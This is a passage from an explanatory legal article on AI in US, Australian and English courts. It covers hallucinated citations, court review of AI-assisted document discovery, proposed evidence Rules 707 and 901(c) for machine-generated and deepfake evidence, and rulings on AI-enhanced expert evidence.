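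Other courts doubt that they need such a rule. The Fifth Circuit rejected a proposed AI certification in 2024 because lawyers already had a duty to check their filings. The Supreme Court of Texas has preliminarily approved a narrower rule, under which signing a filing would certify that its citations, quotations and holdings aren't fabricated. *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, issued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, goes further than any of these in one respect, by requiring everyone who helped draft a filing to sign.

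Nobody has yet shown that certificates reduce errors. Henderson reports that Charlotin, who keeps the database of hallucination cases, has seen fewer cases this year and attributes the drop to greater awareness and better models. A certificate may still help by giving a hurried lawyer a specific list of checks, which the "reasonable inquiry" standard doesn't provide.

### When the opponent misses the error

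The drug maker's lawyers will read the firm's motion closely, so they are well placed to catch a false citation. But opposing counsel failed to catch one in *Dec v. Mullin*, which the Seventh Circuit decided in March 2026.

Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes a lawyer who cited two nonexistent cases and a false quotation in the standard-of-review section of his brief. At oral argument he denied using AI. He later admitted in a letter that he had copied the cases from another brief, which nobody could locate. The court only admonished him, because he was contrite, the error was unintentional and nobody disputed the legal standard that the fake cases supported.

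The judges added that opposing counsel's failure to catch the errors "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree." They didn't create a duty to audit an opponent's brief, and there is a good argument against one, since it would burden the careful side with the careless side's mistakes. But lawyers already have to read the authorities an opponent cites in order to answer them. Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit warns lawyers after finding fake case in filing* (2026) reports that in another Tenth Circuit case, the government pointed out that a decision its opponent had cited was fictional. A fake case is more likely to escape notice in undisputed background law, like that in *Dec*, because neither side has a reason to look it up.

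Telling opponents about errors in their filing before raising them with the court can save everyone time. In a 2026 bankruptcy case in New York, lawyers told the other side that its emergency motion contained hallucinated citations. That side then reported the errors to the court and credited its opponents with finding them.

### Challenging a review without its error rates

False citations are easy to expose because the other side can look them up. The firm cannot check the drug maker's document review this way, because the documents the review missed are on the drug maker's servers.

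The plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn Premium subscribers who accuse the company of monopolizing a market, had this problem. LinkedIn planned to run 25 search strings over the files of 19 people and have Relativity's aiR classify the documents that matched. LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that there was no training set, that aiR made the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people checked samples of each type of decision.

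The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to drop the search strings and run aiR on all the files. They also asked for elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people validating aiR's predictions. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests in a ruling that one law firm dates to June 30, 2026, and another to July 1.

*Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) explains Beeler's reasoning. Running aiR on everything would have been a substantial burden, since the files of just two of the 19 people came to roughly 800 gigabytes. The plaintiffs had also never argued that the search strings were too narrow. Beeler told the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days and left the plaintiffs free to come back to court.

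She refused to order disclosure of the error figures for two reasons. First, an earlier order in the case required LinkedIn only to announce that it would use TAR, and it had done so. Second, the plaintiffs were asking for "discovery on discovery," or information about how the other side searched. Courts disfavor such requests unless the requesting side can identify a specific deficiency in what it received, and the plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the target population, 204,444 documents.

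One objection is that a requesting party can hardly show a deficiency without the figures. Suppose 10% of those 204,444 documents are responsive. At a recall of 90%, the plaintiffs would miss about 2,000 responsive documents, and at 60% they would miss about 8,200. Either way, they would receive thousands of emails and couldn't tell from the number how many were missing. If the review overlooked a code name, the gap would be especially hard to notice, because none of the documents the plaintiffs received would contain it.

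They do have some ways to find a deficiency. A former employee may have kept an email that the company didn't hand over. A produced message may mention an attachment that never arrived, or the production may contain no messages from a busy manager for a month. Witnesses can describe documents under oath. The firm in the drug case should look for such gaps as soon as the first documents arrive. But this evidence tends to reveal documents that someone already knows about, and the most damaging missing documents may be ones that nobody outside the company has heard of.

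The argument against disclosing error rates is that discovery has to be proportionate to the needs of the case. Every review misses something, so disclosing an elusion rate (the share of discarded documents that were relevant) can start a dispute even when the review was good, and each answer can lead to further questions. Lawyers who reviewed documents by hand rarely had to disclose their error rates. The lawyer who signs the response also faces mandatory sanctions if the inquiry behind it was unreasonable.

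Proportionality is a strong argument against running AI over terabytes of extra files, but a much weaker one against disclosing figures that already exist. LinkedIn's staff were already checking samples of each type of decision, presumably including documents that aiR had marked not responsive, so an elusion estimate would probably have needed little more than arithmetic. The threat of sanctions is also a weak deterrent if the other side never learns that the review was poor.

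If a court orders disclosure only of figures that exist, however, a party could avoid bad figures by not measuring. It is better for the parties to agree on a test before the review begins, as they did in the Zelis case. Beeler's first reason depended on an order that required very little. If that order had included a validation protocol like the one in *Broiler Chicken*, the plaintiffs could have demanded the results without proving a deficiency.

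Arnold & Porter calls the ruling "the right result." Toal and colleagues write that LinkedIn's use of aiR was defensible because of the process around it, including sampling and validation. Both firms often represent large companies, which benefit from the ruling. Beeler didn't order LinkedIn to disclose its sampling results, so her decision is evidence that a court will tolerate AI review, but not that this review was accurate.

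### What to record and what to disclose

A defensible process leaves records that let someone else reconstruct what happened. No US rule prescribes the following list, and a court order or agreement may require more disclosure than the list covers.

| Record | When the other side should see it |
|---|---|
| People, devices and folders searched, and files excluded because the software couldn't read them | At the start |
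| Search terms and other filters, with the number of documents each one removed | At the start |
| The tool and its exact version, who or what makes the final decision, and how people check it | At the start |
| The validation plan, with a date that shows it came before the test | At the start, preferably as an agreed protocol |
| Sample sizes and results, with confidence intervals and any failed tests | When the review ends |
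| Every version of the instructions to the model | Only by agreement or order, unless the missed documents point to a faulty instruction |
| The coding of each sampled document, with later changes and the reasons for them | In a dispute, perhaps through a special master |
| Reviewers' approvals, overrides and results on planted errors | Normally not, but a judge may ask |
| The passage that supports each claim in the chronology | Normally not, unless a party offers the chronology as evidence |
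| The version of each filing that someone checked, and who read the authorities | Only if someone questions the filing |

A party that plans to disclose test results should disclose all of them. If it reports a recall of 82% but omits an earlier result of 61%, a judge may order it to release the rest, and the omission will look worse than the lower result would have.

Expert witnesses need stricter rules. After the order against the Conservation Law Foundation, they and their assistants should save their prompts from the first day and expect to disclose them.

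### AI that finds evidence and AI that produces it

Suppose a language model finds an email in which the sales director tells staff to drop the liver warning. The firm offers the jury the email, not the model's label. The judge will want to know whether the email is genuine and relevant, and whether the rule against hearsay (out-of-court statements offered as true) excludes it. Hearsay shouldn't be a problem, because the company's own employee wrote the email about their job. How the firm found the email makes almost no difference, just as it wouldn't matter if a paralegal had found it by luck.

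It is different if the firm wants the jury to hear the software's finding that 62% of 10,000 recorded sales calls never mentioned liver damage. Jurors cannot check that figure by looking at it, so the firm is asking them to trust the software.

The chronology falls between these examples. Under Rule 1006 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can use a summary to prove the content of documents too numerous to examine in court, as long as the other side can see the originals. The summary has to be accurate and fair, so the firm would call someone who had compared it with the documents. If the chronology includes argument for the firm's side, the judge may allow it only as an illustrative aid, which helps the jury follow the testimony but isn't evidence.

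### Authentication and reliability

To authenticate an item under Rule 901, the side offering it must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what that side claims. This standard is low. A witness who recognizes the sales director's address and writing style may be enough, and so may the fact that the drug maker itself handed over the email. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate the output of a process or system with evidence that describes the process and shows that it produces an accurate result.

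Rule 702 governs expert opinions and is more demanding. Since a 2023 amendment, its text has made clear that the side offering the expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury
- the testimony has a basis in sufficient facts or data
- the expert used reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case

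An expert on the sales calls would therefore need to know how often the software is wrong on recordings like these. Suppose it correctly flags 95% of the calls that never mention liver damage but also wrongly flags 15% of those that do. If s is the true share of calls without a mention, then:

0.95s + 0.15(1 − s) = 0.62

s ≈ 59%

If the software wrongly flags 30% of the calls that do mention liver damage, the estimated share of calls that left it out drops to about 49%, and the firm can no longer claim that most calls did so. In either case, a certificate that the program produced the 62% figure would satisfy the rules on authentication, but it would not show how often the software errs.

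### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI. It is less clear what happens when no expert testifies. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who presents a facial recognition result but only pressed the button and has no idea how the system works. The hearsay rule probably doesn't help, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine software.

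The committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the version published in August 2025, a party offering "machine-generated" evidence without an expert would have to satisfy Rule 702 if the evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. The proposal exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

After the public comments, the committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. The revised text applies to "a product of artificial intelligence" and restates the four requirements of Rule 702. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The party offering the evidence would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice before trial.

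The draft note to the rule lists points for a judge to consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and what records the system keeps. A firm that followed the table above would already have much of this material for the sales calls.

Among the proposal's critics, the Justice Department considers Rule 702 sufficient and the problem speculative. According to Proskauer, a law firm, the American Association for Justice objected that the first version could make it harder to admit routine material such as location data and surveillance footage. Others feared that the cost of experts would favor wealthy parties. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argued that the wording would let in more unreliable evidence rather than less. A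 witness at a hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) wanted standards written for machines, so that judges wouldn't have to adapt vocabulary meant for human experts.

The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association, which supported the rule, told the committee that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. That is a good answer to the claim that there is no problem yet. A defendant with an overworked public defender is least able to expose a bad result without the rule's help.

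The proposal has stalled. Proskauer reports that the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting committees, decided in June 2026 not to act on it. Furman's report shows that his committee had made the same decision on May 7 and sent the draft up only for information. According to Baker Botts, outside specialists who spoke to the committee on October 15 struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" evidence from the ordinary use of software. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The revised text would need another round of public comment, so on the usual schedule it could hardly take effect before the end of 2029.

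Ontario is further along. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that the province's rules committee has sent the attorney general a proposal under which parties would disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts.

### A separate draft for deepfakes

Rule 707 would cover only evidence that a party admits is AI output. Furman's committee has drafted Rule 901(c) for suspected fakes but is keeping it in reserve. Under that draft, if the firm offered a recording of a sales representative and the drug maker claimed it was synthetic, the drug maker would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated it. The firm would then have to show that the recording is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets. Testimony from a witness that the voice sounds right usually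 wouldn't be enough, since a good fake would fool that witness.

The committee doubts that it needs the rule yet. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had dealt with a deepfake challenge, though that count leaves out fakes that nobody challenged. Judges have also managed without a special rule. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) describes a California judge who dismissed a case after noticing that a supposed witness's mouth movements didn't match the words. In a Canadian case, the accused claimed that videos of them with a handgun were deepfakes. The judge admitted the videos because the accused had offered only suspicion, while testimony confirmed that the accused looked the same when arrested as in the videos.

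### Three rulings on AI in expert evidence

In *State v. Puloka*, a Washington State murder case over a shooting outside a bar, the defense hired a videographer, who used AI software to sharpen a bystander's phone video. The prosecution's analyst testified that the new version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so at least 15 of every 16 came from the software, not the camera. Ordinary enlargement also adds pixels, but with a fixed formula that another analyst can repeat. The videographer didn't know what material the AI had been trained on.

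In March 2024 the judge excluded the enhanced video. Washington admits novel scientific evidence only if specialists generally accept the method behind it, and the defense hadn't shown that forensic video analysts accept this technique. The jury could still see the original. The main difficulty was that the defense couldn't show that the added detail matched what had happened outside the bar. Authentication was less of a problem, since everyone knew where the video came from and what had changed it.

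*Matter of Weber*, decided in New York in October 2024, concerned a family trust. An expert on damages had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to cross-check his calculations, but he couldn't remember his prompts or explain how Copilot had produced its answers. The judge asked Copilot on three computers what $250,000 in a certain investment fund would have grown to over about 16 years, and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000.

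The answers differ by only about 0.3%, which wouldn't matter in many damages estimates, and three identical answers could all have been wrong. The missing prompts were a more serious problem because nobody could repeat or correct the expert's check without them. A spreadsheet would have shown every step. The judge also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can hold a hearing on its reliability. His decision doesn't bind other courts.

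*Kohls v. Ellison* was a challenge to a Minnesota law against election deepfakes. The state's expert, Jeff Hancock of Stanford University, studies how people use technology to deceive one another. He used GPT-4o to help draft his declaration, which he made under penalty of perjury. It cited two articles that don't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock stood by his opinions and offered a corrected version. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino rejected the correction and excluded the original declaration because the false references had destroyed his credibility with the court.

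She didn't have to decide whether his opinions were sound or whether GPT-4o is reliable. She also suggested that a reasonable inquiry under Rule 11 may now require lawyers to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the result. Before filing the report, the firm should ask its liver specialist both questions in writing and look up the references regardless of the answers.

An expert vouched for the AI's work in each of these cases, so Rule 707 wouldn't have applied. That supports the Justice Department's view that existing rules can handle the best-known examples. The concern remains for criminal cases in which a police officer presents a machine's conclusion and no expert appears.

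### New South Wales

US courts mostly ask whether AI-assisted evidence is reliable, but the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, has restricted how people may prepare some evidence. Under its Practice Note SC Gen 23, in effect since February 2025, nobody may use generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit, witness statement or character reference, or to rephrase, strengthen or dilute what the witness said. The document must state that AI didn't generate its content. Experts need the court's permission to draft a report with generative AI.

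The practice note allows generative AI for other work, including chronologies and document summaries. Lawyers may also use it to help write legal arguments if they verify the citations without relying on generative AI. That condition would rule out what the lawyer in *Flycatcher* said he had done.

The drug case illustrates the reason for the ban. A patient tells the firm, "She never said anything about my liver." A chatbot could rewrite this as "The representative failed to disclose the risk of liver damage," which sounds better but suggests that the patient knew about a duty to disclose. The patient may come to remember the polished version, and the drug maker can't question the chatbot about the change.

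Lawyers have always reshaped witness statements too, and New South Wales doesn't forbid them from drafting these statements. The ban on AI also takes a useful tool away from witnesses who write poorly or have a disability, although the court exempts software that merely corrects spelling or grammar. Enforcement depends largely on honesty, because nobody can reliably detect a few sentences that AI has rephrased. The rule is still simple to follow, and a false statement about AI use would expose the witness and the lawyer to serious penalties.

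### England and Wales

England and Wales have relied more on general rules about witness evidence. A witness statement should be in the witness's own words if practicable, and the witness signs a statement of truth. In the Business and Property Courts, lawyers preparing a trial statement must also avoid leading questions, and using a chatbot that suggests better wording could easily break that rule. In an interim report in February 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, proposed moving closer to the position in New South Wales by having lawyers declare that AI hadn't generated the content of certain trial witness statements. For other court documents, the council thought it was generally enough for a named lawyer to take responsibility.

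English law on computer evidence starts from the opposite assumption to draft Rule 707. Until 2000, anyone who offered a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works correctly unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The defendant therefore has to find the fault, often in a system that belongs to the accuser.

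In the Post Office scandal, more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, an accounting system with errors that made money appear to be missing. Defendants couldn't prove the errors because the Post Office and its supplier held the records. The defendants were in the same position as the *Schulte* plaintiffs, except that they could go to prison. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption, and suggested treating complex software differently from simple devices such as breath-testing machines. The request itself didn't change the law.

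The presumption fits language models particularly poorly. A cash register that adds up wrongly has a fault that an engineer may be able to find. But a language model that turns a manager's question into an order may be working exactly as its developer designed it, so proof that the computer was working properly would do very little to help a court decide whether the sentence is true.
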